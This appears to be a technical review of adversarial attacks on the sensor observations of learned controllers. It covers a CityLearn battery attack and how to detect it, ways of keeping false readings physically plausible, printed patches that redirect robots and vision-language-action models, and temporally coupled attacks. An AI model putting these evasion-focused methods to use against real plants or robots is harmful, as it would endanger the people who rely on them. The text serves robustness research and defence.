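Broda-Milian lowered the budget to a level where the step changes looked reasonable but the attack still did some harm. The thesis and the later paper both analyse the resulting attack, which uses projected gradient descent against a policy that can choose any charging rate. The attack is designed to make the policy charge when it would have discharged, and vice versa. The budget is ε = 0.03 for most features, 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ for net electricity consumption, and zero for the six time features and solar generation. Every altered value stays between 0 and 1.

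An earlier version of the attack used a software library's option to leave chosen features unchanged. The step changes of those features still rose, which Broda-Milian attributed to a likely bug, so the final attack uses separate code. Solar generation, which the final attack should leave unchanged, has a ratio of exactly 1, as expected if that code works.

The table compares the attack with each feature's natural rate of change. The measured ratio is the mean step change under attack divided by the mean step change without an attack. The model's ratio comes from the formula above, with d set to the mean step change without an attack.

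| Feature | Mean natural step | ε ÷ natural step | Model's ratio | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor temperature | 0.026 | 1.15 | 1.65 | 1.49 |
| Carbon intensity | 0.026 | 1.15 | 1.65 | 1.47 |
| Net electricity consumption | 0.00064 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| Relative humidity | 0.049 | 0.61 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| Non-shiftable load | 0.060 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| Diffuse irradiance | 0.063 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
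| Direct irradiance | 0.070 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| Electricity price | 0.072 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Battery charge | 0.082 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Solar generation | 0.00026 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The general pattern fits the model. Temperature and carbon intensity, for which ε exceeds the natural step, vary almost 50% more from step to step, while the variation in load, irradiance and battery charge increases by less than 10%. But the model is only an illustration, and the individual numbers show where its assumptions fail.

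### Why the model misses

The table's calculation uses the average movement for every hour. Real features move more in some hours than in others, and the attack adds movement in the quiet hours without removing any in the busy ones. If a feature stays still half the time and moves by 0.14 the other half, its mean step is 0.07, and the table's method gives no rise. An hour-by-hour calculation adds 0.03 to the still hours and nothing to the others, which raises the mean to 0.085, or 1.21 times its original value.

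The published standard errors allow a rough estimate of this unevenness. Multiplying them by the square root of 8,760 gives the standard deviation of the hourly steps. For temperature, this is 0.028, about the same as the mean step. An exponential distribution, which has many small values and a long tail of larger ones, also has a standard deviation equal to its mean. If the steps were exponentially distributed, the model would predict ratios of 1.70 for temperature, 1.26 for humidity and 1.11 for battery charge, each higher than the measured ratio.

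The attacker's choices probably account for much of this gap. Projected gradient descent doesn't choose the direction of each perturbation at random, and because neighbouring hours tend to be similar, the most damaging direction may often stay the same. If every temperature perturbation were full-sized, a change of direction in about 37% of hours or fewer, instead of the 50% expected by chance, would be enough to explain the measured 1.49. Some perturbations are also smaller than ε, as Broda-Milian notes, which lowers the ratio. The published averages aren't enough to determine how much each factor contributes.

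### Features that are fast on average and still for hours

Electricity price has one of the largest mean steps in the table, above 2ε, but that average comes from a few large jumps between long flat periods. *MERLIN* (2023), a study of battery control that used data from the same Californian homes, lists the tariff behind these numbers. From October to May, electricity costs $0.20 per kWh except between 4 p.m. and 9 p.m., when it costs $0.50. Averaged with the 22 hours of no change, these two daily jumps come to about 7% of the price range per hour, the figure in the table.

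In those 22 still hours, random pushes of ±ε would create an average step of 0.03, and the overall ratio would be about 1.4. The rule that values must stay between 0 and 1 reduces this. The off-peak price sits at the bottom of its range, so the attacker can only raise it, and a random choice between no change and +ε creates an average step of only 0.015. With this correction, the model predicts about 1.2 for the October–May tariff, which matches the measurement. (The thesis also gives the increase in the mean step as $0.015 per kWh, which would make the ratio about 1.6. The two figures agree if the 0.015 is actually in normalised units.)

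Direct solar irradiance behaves similarly. It is zero for roughly half the hours in a year, and at night the attacker can only raise it. If half the hours each gained 0.015, the mean step would rise from 0.07 to about 0.078, a ratio of 1.11. The measured ratio is 1.09.

Broda-Milian's plots show spikes in irradiance at night. The budget allows up to 28.6 W/m² of added direct light, less than half the feature's average hourly step of about 67 W/m². A change of that size would go unnoticed on a cloudy afternoon, but at midnight the true step is zero, so anyone who knows the time can see that the reading is wrong. The yearly mean step is therefore a poor benchmark for features that follow the sun or a timetable. A defender would do better to compare each step with the usual steps at that hour and season.

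### Steps that the attack changes for real

The false readings also change how the policy uses the battery, which changes how some features actually move. The ratios for these features therefore combine false movement with real movement.

This affects battery charge and net consumption, as the thesis says, but not carbon intensity, which the thesis also lists. *CityLearn v2* (2024), which documents the simulator, lists carbon intensity as a feature that does not depend on the controller's actions, because the simulator reads it from a file. Carbon intensity describes the whole grid's electricity, which one house's battery doesn't change, although the battery does affect the house's total emissions. The measurements are consistent with this. Carbon intensity and temperature have the same mean natural step and the same budget, and their ratios under attack are 1.47 and 1.49. The difference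 would probably be larger if the battery were adding movement to carbon intensity.

The attack probably causes real changes in net consumption. With exponentially distributed steps, the model predicts a ratio of 1.36 for net consumption, but the measured ratio is 1.50, even though the ratios for temperature, humidity and battery charge were all below their predictions. When the attack makes the policy charge the battery at a time when it would otherwise have discharged it, the house draws more from the grid. A jump in net consumption can therefore be an accurate reading of the attack's harm, and a monitor that removed it as a sensor error would remove evidence of that harm.

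Battery charge is harder to interpret. Its ratio of 1.07 is close to what the false readings alone might produce, but the attack could also have made the true charge change faster or slower. Recording the true charge alongside the altered reading would separate the two effects.

How much these features normally change between time steps also depends on the policy. A policy that uses the battery gently produces smaller changes, so the same 3-point error in the charge reading would be easier to notice than with a policy that fills and empties the battery every day. A step-change threshold set for one controller may need resetting after the controller is updated.

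### Judging a single reading

A defender can't tell from a higher average step change which readings are false. Broda-Milian and colleagues found that 97.6% of the step changes under attack were within the range of the original step changes. For the features whose mean step increased most, the original and attacked distributions overlapped almost entirely, with fewer than 10 outliers.

They also report that 15.3% "have more than one outlying feature", without stating what this is a percentage of. If the 97.6% counts whole observations, only 2.4% of observations, or about 210 hours of the year, contain any outlying feature. The 15.3% must then be a share of those, or about 32 hours. If the 97.6% counts each feature's steps separately, the 15.3% could be a share of all observations, or about 1,340 hours. The larger number would be much better for a defender, but the smaller one seems more likely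 because the features the attack affected most had so few outliers.

Staying within the original range is also a very easy test to pass. In the thesis, the largest natural temperature step is about 0.29, or 7.6 °C in an hour, compared with an average of 0.7 °C. The attack adds at most 1.6 °C to a step, so it can only set a new record in an hour when the temperature was already changing by at least 6 °C. A single unusual hour can set the limit for the whole year. The 97.6% figure is evidence that the attack rarely creates unprecedented jumps, but it is little evidence that the altered readings look typical.

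A stricter threshold causes more false alarms. Suppose the natural temperature steps follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.69 °C, and the attacker adds or subtracts 0.8 °C at random. An alarm set at 2 °C would go off in about 5.5% of normal hours and 17% of attacked ones. Over a year with no attack, it would go off about 480 times. If someone then attacked for a single day, it would go off about four times that day, so fewer than 1% of all the alarms would be caused by the attack. Raising the threshold to 4 °C would cut the false alarms to about 27 a year, but it would catch only about 1 attacked hour in 100.

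Looking at all the features together can help if they are combined in the right way. Broda-Milian and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance between successive observations, which is the largest step change of any feature, and found that the attacked observations weren't outliers. In most hours the largest step comes from a fast feature such as irradiance or battery charge, so an unusual temperature change of 0.06 doesn't affect the distance. Dividing each step by that feature's usual step first would give the slow features more weight. They suggest that machine learning applied to all the features' step changes might separate attacked observations from normal ones, but they consider judging single observations outside the scope of their work.

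Averaging over time is a more promising way to detect the attack. The attack raises the mean temperature step by 0.34 °C, while individual natural steps have a standard deviation of about 0.75 °C. If the hours were independent, the increase would be about two standard errors after a day and six after a week. Weather is correlated from one hour to the next, so evidence would build up more slowly, but a long attack still gives a defender far more evidence than a short one. Broda-Milian and colleagues ran a maximum mean discrepancy test on a whole year of step changes, and it distinguished the attacked readings from the true ones. An attacker who needs to cause only a few hours of badly timed charging might never produce enough data for such a test.

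### The benchmark depends on the data

Detectability depends on the time between readings as well as on the sensor, because temperature usually changes less over shorter intervals. *MERLIN* describes combining one-minute household meter records into the hourly values used in the CityLearn data. If the temperature changed steadily within each hour, a controller that acted every ten minutes would receive readings that differed by about 0.12 °C on average. The same 0.8 °C budget, with a new random sign at each reading, would then multiply the mean step by about 7, compared with 1.65 for hourly readings. An attack that blends in with hourly data could therefore be obvious in the one-minute readings from the same thermometer.

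According to *MERLIN*, the houses are also well inland, in Fontana, but the temperatures come from a typical-year weather file for Los Angeles International Airport, where the nearby ocean evens out the temperature. A thermometer at one of the houses would probably show larger swings, so a false reading of 0.8 °C would stand out less than it does in the simulator. A detector tuned to the airport's weather could also flag an ordinary hot afternoon in Fontana as an attack.

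## How is a single altered observation kept physically possible?

A false reading can stay within its budget and still be physically impossible. At midnight, when direct sunlight is zero, the CityLearn budget of 28.6 W/m² would let an attacker report −20 W/m². Where one wire splits into two, a small change to one ammeter's reading means the two branch currents no longer sum to the incoming current. Researchers exclude such readings by adding plausibility constraints to the search for a damaging perturbation.

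### The attack as a constrained problem

Let x be the true observation in physical units and π the policy. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that makes the loss L(π(x + δ)) as large as possible while meeting these conditions:

- |δᵢ| ≤ εᵢ(x), so feature i changes by no more than its own budget, which may depend on the true state
- lᵢ ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ uᵢ, so the altered reading stays within its valid range
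- δᵢ = 0 for every feature the attacker can't change
- g(x + δ) ≤ b, so the altered readings still fit together.

The function g can express almost any relation between features. For example, two inequalities, one in each direction, make two quantities equal. The ordinary ε-ball is the special case with the same ε for every normalised feature and no other constraints.

Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, use the general form g(x) ≤ b for attacks on classifiers. They require only that g be differentiable, so that a gradient-based search can use it. They look for the smallest perturbation, in the ℓ2 norm, that meets the constraints and makes the classifier wrong. For a controller, there is seldom a single wrong output that counts as a successful attack, so fixing the limits and maximising the harm usually makes more sense.

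The state-adversarial decision process can represent all these conditions, because its set B(s) of allowed readings can differ for every state s. Work on controllers often doesn't use this flexibility. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026), which trains a policy to regulate voltage on a power network, defines a separate set of false states for each true state, but gives an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ bound as the typical choice. Constraints on the relations between features are relatively rare even in research on tabular classifiers. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, found such constraints in 28 studies, fewer than had limits on which features can change or what values they can take. Only 13 studies enforced all three.

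### Limits on one feature at a time

Some valid ranges come from physics. For example, irradiance can't be negative, and a battery can't be more than 100% full. Other ranges come only from the data. In the constrained CityLearn attack, which keeps normalised values between 0 and 1, the false temperature can't be higher than the temperature in the hottest hour of the recorded year. A slightly hotter hour is possible, so this limit is stricter than physics requires.

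Broda-Milian added limits of 0 and 1 after an attack library produced values outside that range. The limits reduced the attack's adversarial regret by over a third, probably because several features are at one end of their range for many hours, and the attacker can then change them in only one direction.

The budget and the valid range together limit each feature to an interval. If the true direct irradiance is 10 W/m², the attacker may report anything from 0 to 38.6 W/m². The search clips the reading to that interval after every step.

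A mask is a list of features with a perturbation budget of zero. It covers the readings an attacker can't alter, or can't alter credibly. For example, a controller usually has its own clock, so a false hour would conflict with it. In Broda-Milian's experiments, masking the six time features made almost no difference to the regret. In a large plant, an attacker may have access to only a few sensors, so the mask covers the rest.

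Fixing the clock also restricts other features, such as the electricity price, which the tariff sets by time of day. The constrained CityLearn attack can raise the off-peak price from $0.20 to $0.21, which is within the budget and the range but isn't on the tariff. If the attacker could use only listed prices, a one-cent budget would not allow any change to the price.

Each instrument can have its own perturbation budget, based on its accuracy. Broda-Milian instead based the limits for a second attacker, a neural network trained to choose perturbations, on how much each feature typically changes between readings. These limits stayed fixed throughout the episode.

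Fixed limits work poorly when a feature's plausible values depend on the situation, as with the false sunlight at night in the CityLearn attack. Broda-Milian recommends setting ε to zero whenever such a feature's true value is zero. This removes the spikes at midnight, but the rule is crude. A true reading of 1 W/m² just after sunrise restores the full budget, so the attacker can report 29.6 W/m². Direct irradiance is also zero under heavy cloud at noon, so the rule forbids a false reading of 20 W/m² that nobody would question.

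A ceiling based on the sun's position would handle both cases better. The reading could never exceed what a cloudless sky would deliver at that time, which is nothing at night and very little at sunrise. For an electricity meter, the budget could grow with the reading. A meter accurate to 2% may be wrong by 0.04 kWh when the load is 2 kWh and by 0.14 kWh when it is 7 kWh. Neither change complicates the search, because the true observation fixes every interval before the search begins.

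### Relations between features

A house's net electricity consumption equals its load, minus its solar output, plus the energy going into the battery. Suppose the load is 2 kWh, the panels produce 1.5 kWh and the battery takes in 1 kWh, so that net consumption is 1.5 kWh. The constrained CityLearn attack can raise the load reading by 0.2 kWh and lower the net reading by 0.43 kWh. If all the readings cover the same hour, they then imply that the battery took in only 0.37 kWh. Each false reading looks ordinary by itself, but the controller could detect the discrepancy because it ordered the charging.

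Li, Yang and colleagues (2020) built such relations into the search in *ConAML*. They designed the method for machine-learning models in cyber-physical systems generally, which are physical plants and networks that computers monitor and run, but they tested it by attacking classifiers that look for false data, not control policies.

The method covers linear relations. An equality has the form Φx = c, where Φ is a matrix of coefficients and c is a list of constants. The true readings x satisfy it, so the altered readings x + δ also satisfy it if and only if Φδ = 0. Any sum of perturbations that meet this condition also meets it, so the search can take many small steps.

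In each step, the method treats some of the altered readings as free and calculates the rest from them. It follows the gradient for the free readings and then scales the whole step so that its largest change equals a chosen size.

Inequality constraints have the form Φx ≤ c. For example, if a pipe feeds two metered branches and possibly others, the flow in the pipe must be at least the sum of the two metered flows. Under these constraints, the search follows the gradient until a step would break an inequality. It then treats that inequality as an equality and moves along the boundary.

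### A worked example with three ammeters

A wire carrying current 1 splits into two wires carrying currents 2 and 3. Charge doesn't accumulate at the junction, so current 1 must equal current 2 plus current 3. Suppose the true readings are 10, 6 and 4 A, and the attacker may change each by at most 0.5 A.

An ordinary ℓ∞ attack might choose the perturbation (0.5, −0.5, 0.5), which would change the meter readings from 10, 6 and 4 A to 10.5, 5.5 and 4.5 A. The two branch readings would then add up to 10 A, which is 0.5 A less than the reading for the total current.

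Projection finds the nearest perturbation that restores the balance. It subtracts a third of the 0.5 error from the first change and adds the same amount to each of the other two, giving (0.333, −0.333, 0.667). The currents now balance, but the third change exceeds the limit of 0.5.

Clipping the third change to 0.5 would upset the balance again, by 0.167 A. Multiplying all three changes by 0.75 instead preserves the balance. The changes become (0.25, −0.25, 0.5), and the meters read 10.25, 5.75 and 4.5 A.

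With these numbers, the scaled perturbation is also the allowed one nearest to the original, but this isn't true in general. Alternating between projection and clipping would approach the same perturbation, and each round would cut the imbalance to a third.

Scaling works poorly when a reading is already at the end of its range. If current 3 were truly zero and its meter couldn't show negative values, any perturbation that lowered it would have to be scaled to zero, even if the other two readings were far from their limits. A search that handles the limits separately could leave current 3 unchanged and alter currents 1 and 2 together.

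The perturbation also depends on which readings are free in ConAML. With currents 2 and 3 free, the original changes to those two meters require no change in current 1, which gives (0, −0.5, 0.5). With currents 1 and 2 free, current 3 would have to rise by 1 A, and scaling the step back to the limit gives (0.25, −0.25, 0.5) again. If the loss is equally sensitive to all three readings, both perturbations have two thirds of the effect of the unbalanced one, and no balanced perturbation within the limit has a larger effect. With unequal sensitivities, one choice could be less effective than the other.

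An attacker who can alter only one of the three meters can't change it without breaking the balance. Li and colleagues argue that in practice a valid perturbation always exists, but they consider only relations among compromised sensors. A relation that includes a protected sensor can leave the attacker with no valid perturbation.

### What ConAML did in two simulated attacks

Li and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated power grid with 39 nodes, where a classifier read 46 line measurements and distinguished normal from false data with 98.3% accuracy. The attacker controlled 10, 13 or 15 of the measurements and had to respect the grid's linear equations.

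The other test used recordings from SWaT, a small but working water-treatment plant built for security research. The classifier read 25 sensors and was 97.2% accurate. The attacker controlled two, five or seven flow meters. In the altered readings, one flow could not exceed another, two flows had to agree to within 0.0403, and the combined flows of two pairs had to agree to within 0.153, in the dataset's units. Each tolerance was twice the largest corresponding discrepancy in the data.

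The table shows the percentage of false records that the defender's classifier still caught. The constrained attackers differ in whether they know the classifier and whether they can see the sensors they haven't compromised.

| Attack | Grid, 10 sensors | Grid, 13 | Grid, 15 | Water, 2 sensors | Water, 5 | Water, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, full knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
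| Constrained, full knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Constrained, classifier unknown | 21.1 | 48.9 | 30.0 | 0 | 53.2 | 89.3 |
| Constrained, other sensors unseen | 0 | 5.4 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Constrained, neither known | 14.4 | 4.3 | 28.1 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

The physical relations barely helped the classifier against an attacker with full knowledge, although they kept the false changes much smaller in the water plant. Controlling more sensors didn't reliably make the attack easier, because each extra sensor can add more relations.

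Oddly, attackers who didn't know the classifier usually did worse when they could see every sensor. A likely reason is that an attacker with this full view stops as soon as the perturbation fools a stand-in classifier, even though it may not fool the real one. An attacker who can't see the other sensors has to find a perturbation that works for many guesses about their readings, so it may also work better on an unfamiliar classifier.

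The least informed attacker needed at most 0.45 seconds per perturbation. Li and colleagues put the sampling period of traditional grid control systems at 2 to 4 seconds, so the constraints don't make the search too slow for that setting.

Nonlinear relations are harder to handle. Li and colleagues deal only with cases where some readings are an explicit function of the others. For example, power equals voltage times current in a direct-current circuit. At 230 V, a false rise in current from 10 to 10.5 A requires the power reading to rise from 2,300 to 2,415 W. The attacker chooses the current and calculates the power, then must check that the 115 W change is within the power meter's perturbation budget.

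### Clipping, projection, penalties and learned models

Clipping guarantees that each reading stays within its own interval and takes almost no computation. It suits ranges, masks and budgets, including those that depend on the state. It can't enforce a relation between features, because it handles each one separately.

Projection can also guarantee relations if it enforces all the conditions together. Li and colleagues rejected projected gradient descent because neural networks aren't convex. This isn't a strong objection, since researchers routinely use the method on neural networks and accept that it may miss the worst perturbation. The projection step depends on the shape of the allowed set. Linear relations and ranges give a convex set, which has a single nearest point. A curved relation may leave several nearest points or make them hard to compute.

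The projection also has to use physical units. Suppose the three ammeters have normalisation ranges of 20, 12 and 8 A. The perturbation (0.25, −0.25, 0.5) balances in normalised units, but in amperes it is (5, −3, 4), which doesn't balance. *GenAI-FDIA* (Razzaque and Hira, 2026) proves a general version of this for standardised data and recommends projecting in physical units.

Some rules involve categories or either-or conditions, which have no useful gradient. *CaFA* (2025) extracts such rules from a dataset and, where necessary, uses a logic solver to change an altered record into one that satisfies them. In a test on phishing data, only 3.3% of the records altered by projected gradient descent satisfied a set of rules that the attack had no access to. When the attack had access to them, all the records satisfied the rules and 67.1% were also misclassified. The guarantee covers only the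 extracted rules. If these are incomplete, the attack can still produce impossible records, and if a rule reflects a coincidence in the data, the attack avoids records that could occur.

Penalties allow perturbations that violate the physical relations but subtract an amount from the loss for every violation. They suit complicated relations because the search needs only a gradient, but they don't guarantee that the result satisfies those relations exactly. In the ammeter example, suppose the loss rises by 1 for each ampere of change in the harmful direction, and the penalty is a weight λ times the square of the imbalance. For λ of at least 1, the best perturbation is out of balance by 1/(2λ) A, which is 0.05 A for λ = 10 and 0.005 A for λ = 100. Very large weights make the search unstable unless its steps are tiny.

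Nishad and colleagues address this with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier for each constraint to the squared penalty. The search updates the multipliers according to the violations, so it can come close to satisfying the constraints exactly with moderate penalty weights. On loan, network traffic, medical and industrial plant data, this raised attack success by 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points over the strongest alternative, counting only examples that met the constraints.

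Another option combines a penalty with a repair step. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes one such attack, CAPGD, which moves each intermediate example back towards the allowed set. Some violation can still remain after the repair. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) tested CAPGD and two other attacks on a classifier with six relations between features. The paper's own refinement method fooled the classifier about as often as plain projected gradient descent and left roughly a tenth as much violation as the next-best method. A test that claims physically possible readings should therefore report the remaining violation in physical units and compare it with the sensors' tolerances.

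Many regularities have no equation. For example, temperature and humidity tend to move in opposite directions during the day, but a warm, humid hour is possible. A model trained on normal data can capture such tendencies. A common choice is an autoencoder, a network that compresses each observation and then reconstructs it. It usually reconstructs unusual observations badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an implausible reading.

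However, learned models don't reliably enforce exact relations. Li and colleagues tested an earlier method that passes altered readings through an autoencoder to make them look normal. The grid classifier detected none of the resulting readings, but over 90% of them still broke the grid's physical constraints. In the water plant, the classifier detected 85% to 88% of the readings produced this way.

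For controllers that work from images, a learned model may be the only practical choice, because nobody can write down the relations between pixels. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, call a state valid if some policy could reach it, and realistic if it is close enough to a valid one. They can't check either condition directly, so they use an autoencoder's reconstruction error instead. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, produces the false observations. In a driving simulator, it can remove the pedestrians from a crossing and leave an otherwise normal street.

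They compared their attacks with norm-bounded ones in the video game Freeway, where a standard policy scores 34.1 without an attack. A policy with a strong defence scored 29.0 under projected gradient descent with a budget of 15/255, and 21.8 under one of the diffusion attacks, which had less than a quarter of the reconstruction error. Pushing the generator harder towards harmful images changed more of the policy's actions but also made the images less realistic.

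The realism score is somewhat circular, because the attack uses the autoencoder's error to guide the images it generates. More importantly, a realistic observation can be very far from the true one. An empty crossing is a realistic scene, but reporting one when people are on the road could kill them. A learned model of normal data therefore doesn't replace a limit on how far the altered observation may differ from the true one.

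### When the attacker changes the scene

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes digital attacks, which change pixel values, from physical attacks, which change the scene in front of the camera, for example by altering a road sign. With a printed pattern, every pixel is a real measurement of light, so the image is by definition physically possible. The attacker's difficulty is predicting what image the camera will record.

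An ε on pixel values is little use here. A small sticker can change the pixels it covers from black to white while leaving the rest untouched. More meaningful limits are the sticker's size, where it can go, and which colours a printer can produce. The attacker chooses a pattern T, and the camera turns it into a different image for each viewing condition τ, which includes distance, angle and lighting. The usual approach, called expectation over transformation, looks for the pattern with the largest average loss:

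maximise over T the average over τ of L(π(image(T, τ)))

A pattern that works only from one exact position would score poorly on this average. Tests on real robots show that a pattern's effect depends on the conditions.

Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, printed a pattern to attack a toy robot that steered by camera around a small enclosure. To allow for camera noise, printer colours and careless mounting, they varied the brightness, contrast, rotation and visible part of the pattern while optimising it. They tested it from 50 angles between −60° and 60°. When the attacker had full knowledge of the policy, the attack succeeded 55% of the time with the pattern directly in front of the robot, and 33% to 48% of the time with it off to one side, above or below.

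Part of the problem is that a flat sheet looks narrower from the side. It appears half as wide from 60° off centre as from straight ahead, and about a sixth as wide from 80°. *Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared a flat pattern with one wrapped around a bottle, using a simulated gripper with a wrist-mounted camera. Seen from within 10° of straight ahead, the flat pattern drew the gripper away from its target and towards itself in 73% of episodes, and the bottle did so in 78%. Between 70° and 90°, the rates fell to 10.6% and 34.2%. Fine details also blur together when the camera is far away, so Lee and colleagues optimised the coarse pattern from a distance before adding detail at closer range.

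They also printed patterns for cubes and cylinders and tested them on a real robot, with 30 trials for each object in each of two settings. The cylinder attracted the robot in 73% of trials in one setting, close to the 76% in simulation, but in only 53% in the other, compared with 75% in simulation. They attribute the losses to lighting, shadows and print quality. Under steady dim or bright light, success ranged from 47% to 57%, but when a screen cast changing light on the scene, it fell to 37% in one setting and 33% in the other. Paint or paper that reflects light differently from the simulated surface could also lower success.

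Newer robot policies take a written instruction along with the camera image, and printed patterns can affect them too. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports a test where a robot arm was told to pick up a toy bee. A pattern on the wall made it pick up a watch instead in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for a pattern from an older method. The optimisation included corrections for perspective and colour. With so few trials, the difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance, but the eight redirected attempts show that the attack can still work when the pattern is printed.

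When a robot has two cameras, an altered observation is physically possible only if both images show the same pattern at the same place in the room, each from its own angle. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) optimises a single pattern for use on different objects and tasks, and keeps the two views consistent when inserting it. A real printed pattern meets this condition automatically, but altering the signal from only one camera violates it. A defender could therefore look for an object that appears in one view but is missing from a part of the other where it should be visible.

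## How is a sequence of altered observations kept physically possible?

Broda-Milian and colleagues point out that a false reading has to be plausible given the reading before it, as well as on its own. Suppose the outdoor temperature is 15.0 °C at midnight, 14.8 °C at 1 a.m. and 14.6 °C at 2 a.m., and an attacker with a budget of 0.8 °C reports 15.8, 14.0 and 15.4 °C. Each false reading is ordinary for a mild night, but together they imply that the air cooled by 1.8 °C in one hour and then warmed by 1.4 °C in the next, while it was still dark.

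Standard attacks don't account for this because they solve a separate problem at every time step. Projected gradient descent starts each hour from the new observation and keeps no record of the previous hour's perturbation. If raising and lowering the temperature are almost equally harmful, a slight change in the true readings can switch the perturbation from +0.8 to −0.8 °C.

The usual mathematical framework, the state-adversarial decision process, has the same gap. The attacker's options depend only on the current state, so the framework can represent a limit based on the last perturbation only if the state includes that perturbation. Broda-Milian kept the trained attacker's limits fixed partly to avoid this complication.

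Some sequences of altered observations break a physical law. Suppose the battery is half full and the policy orders it to charge by a quarter of its capacity. If the attacker lowers the charge reading by 3 percentage points before the order and raises it by 3 points afterwards, the reported charge goes from 47% to 78%, a gain of 31 points when the policy ordered only 25. Charging losses could explain a gain smaller than the policy ordered, but not a larger one. For a stored quantity with known flows in and out, the attacker therefore has to keep the perturbation nearly constant over time.

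### Limiting how fast a perturbation changes

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, add a second budget, ε̄, to the usual one. If δₜ is the perturbation at step t, the attacker must satisfy

‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

They call such perturbations temporally coupled. Their motivating example is wind, which seldom blows hard from one direction and then, a moment later, from the opposite direction. If ε̄ is 2ε or more, the second condition has no effect, because two perturbations within the first budget can't differ by more than 2ε. If ε̄ is zero, the attacker has to choose one offset and keep it.

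Suppose the thermometer's perturbation is limited to ε = 0.8 °C in size and can change by at most ε̄ = 0.1 °C per hour. After a perturbation of 0.3 °C, the next hour's must lie between 0.2 and 0.4 °C. After 0.75 °C, it must lie between 0.65 and 0.8 °C, because ε sets the upper bound. The allowed values form an interval, so the search can enforce both limits by clipping.

Under the coupling limit, the perturbation takes 16 hours to move from −0.8 to +0.8 °C, while an uncoupled attack can do it in one. An attacker who wants days to look warmer and nights cooler has only 12 hours for each half of the cycle, so the perturbation can swing by only 1.2 °C, from −0.6 to +0.6 °C. A constant offset of 0.8 °C still meets the limit because it adds no change between steps.

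The reported temperature step can differ from the true one by at most 0.1 °C. The mean natural step in the CityLearn data is about 0.69 °C, so the attack can raise the mean step by at most 14%. The constrained CityLearn attack, which has no coupling limit, raised it by 49%.

The definition compares successive perturbations, so it doesn't restrict the first one. An attacker who begins with the full 0.8 °C makes the observations jump when the attack starts and again when it stops. A tester can prevent these jumps by treating the perturbations just before and after the attack as zero. The attacker then needs eight hours to reach 0.8 °C and eight more to return to zero, so an attack shorter than 16 hours never reaches the full budget.

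Coupling also forces the attacker to plan ahead. Suppose the attacker has lowered a direct-sunlight reading by 20 W/m² and may change the perturbation by at most 5 W/m² per hour. The attacker has to start undoing the change four hours before sunset. Otherwise, when the true reading reaches zero, every possible altered reading will either be negative or break the coupling limit.

Like ε, the coupling limit ε̄ needs physical units and a separate value for each sensor. It could sensibly be based on how quickly the sensor's own error can change. A thermometer's calibration might drift over months, while sunlight on its housing could add a degree of error within an hour.

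### Coupled attacks on simulated robots

Liang and colleagues tested coupled attacks on five MuJoCo robots: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. They used the usual ε for each and set ε̄ to ε/5, or ε/10 in some of the smaller tasks. A perturbation therefore takes 10 or 20 steps to go from one extreme to the other. Hopper's policy acts every 0.008 seconds, so ten steps last only 0.08 seconds, and these perturbations are smooth only compared with uncoupled ones.

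They compared three main ways of training a robust policy. PA-ATLA-PPO alternates between training the policy and training an attacker against it. WocaR-PPO estimates the worst case without training an attacker. Their own method, GRAD, builds up a collection of policies and a collection of coupled attackers, and trains each new member against a mixture of its opponents. To test each finished policy, they trained a new attacker against it from scratch.

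Under coupled attacks on the readings, GRAD's average reward was 45% higher than the strongest alternative's. Its lead was smaller when each perturbation had to stay close to the mean of the previous ten. For the humanoid, GRAD averaged 2,736, which was 36% higher than WocaR-PPO's 2,017, while PA-ATLA-PPO averaged 1,573. For HalfCheetah, GRAD's lead over the better of the two was only 5%, which is less than the spread in the results.

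Some of GRAD's advantage may come from longer training. It trained for 10 million steps on the three simpler robots and 20 million on the other two, while the alternating methods trained for 2 million or 10 million, depending on task difficulty.

The tests with different values of ε̄ are more informative about coupling itself. The attack on WocaR-PPO worked best at ε̄ = 0.02. When Liang and colleagues relaxed the limit further, WocaR-PPO's reward went up, although the attacker had more options. GRAD's reward stayed about the same.

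### Why a smaller allowed set can do more harm

Every coupled sequence of perturbations is also available to an uncoupled attacker with the same ε. The best uncoupled attack is therefore at least as harmful as the best coupled one. If a coupled attack does more damage than an uncoupled one in an experiment, the search for uncoupled attacks failed to find the worst case.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the smaller set is easier to search. A trained attacker must find a harmful sequence by trial and error, and most sequences that jump around within the ε-ball achieve little. The coupling limit removes many of these sequences but keeps the steady pushes.

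Steady pushes are harmful because errors in physical systems add up over time. Suppose a robot matches its speed to a target with a speed reading that is off by 0.1 m/s. If the error changes sign every 0.01 seconds, the robot strays by about a millimetre and comes back. If the error keeps the same sign for 10 seconds, the robot ends up a metre from where it should be. A walking robot can recover from a push to the left followed by a push to the right, but a constant lean may make it fall. WocaR-PPO's robots tended to fall to one side under coupled attacks.

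Training may also leave a policy unprepared for persistent errors. A policy with memory can learn to average out readings that jump back and forth, but averaging doesn't remove a constant offset. If the attacker used in training mostly produced rapid changes, the policy may have learned a defence that works only against those. A good score under an uncoupled attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness to everything in the ε-ball, and a coupled attack is a useful second test even when the readings don't need to look realistic.

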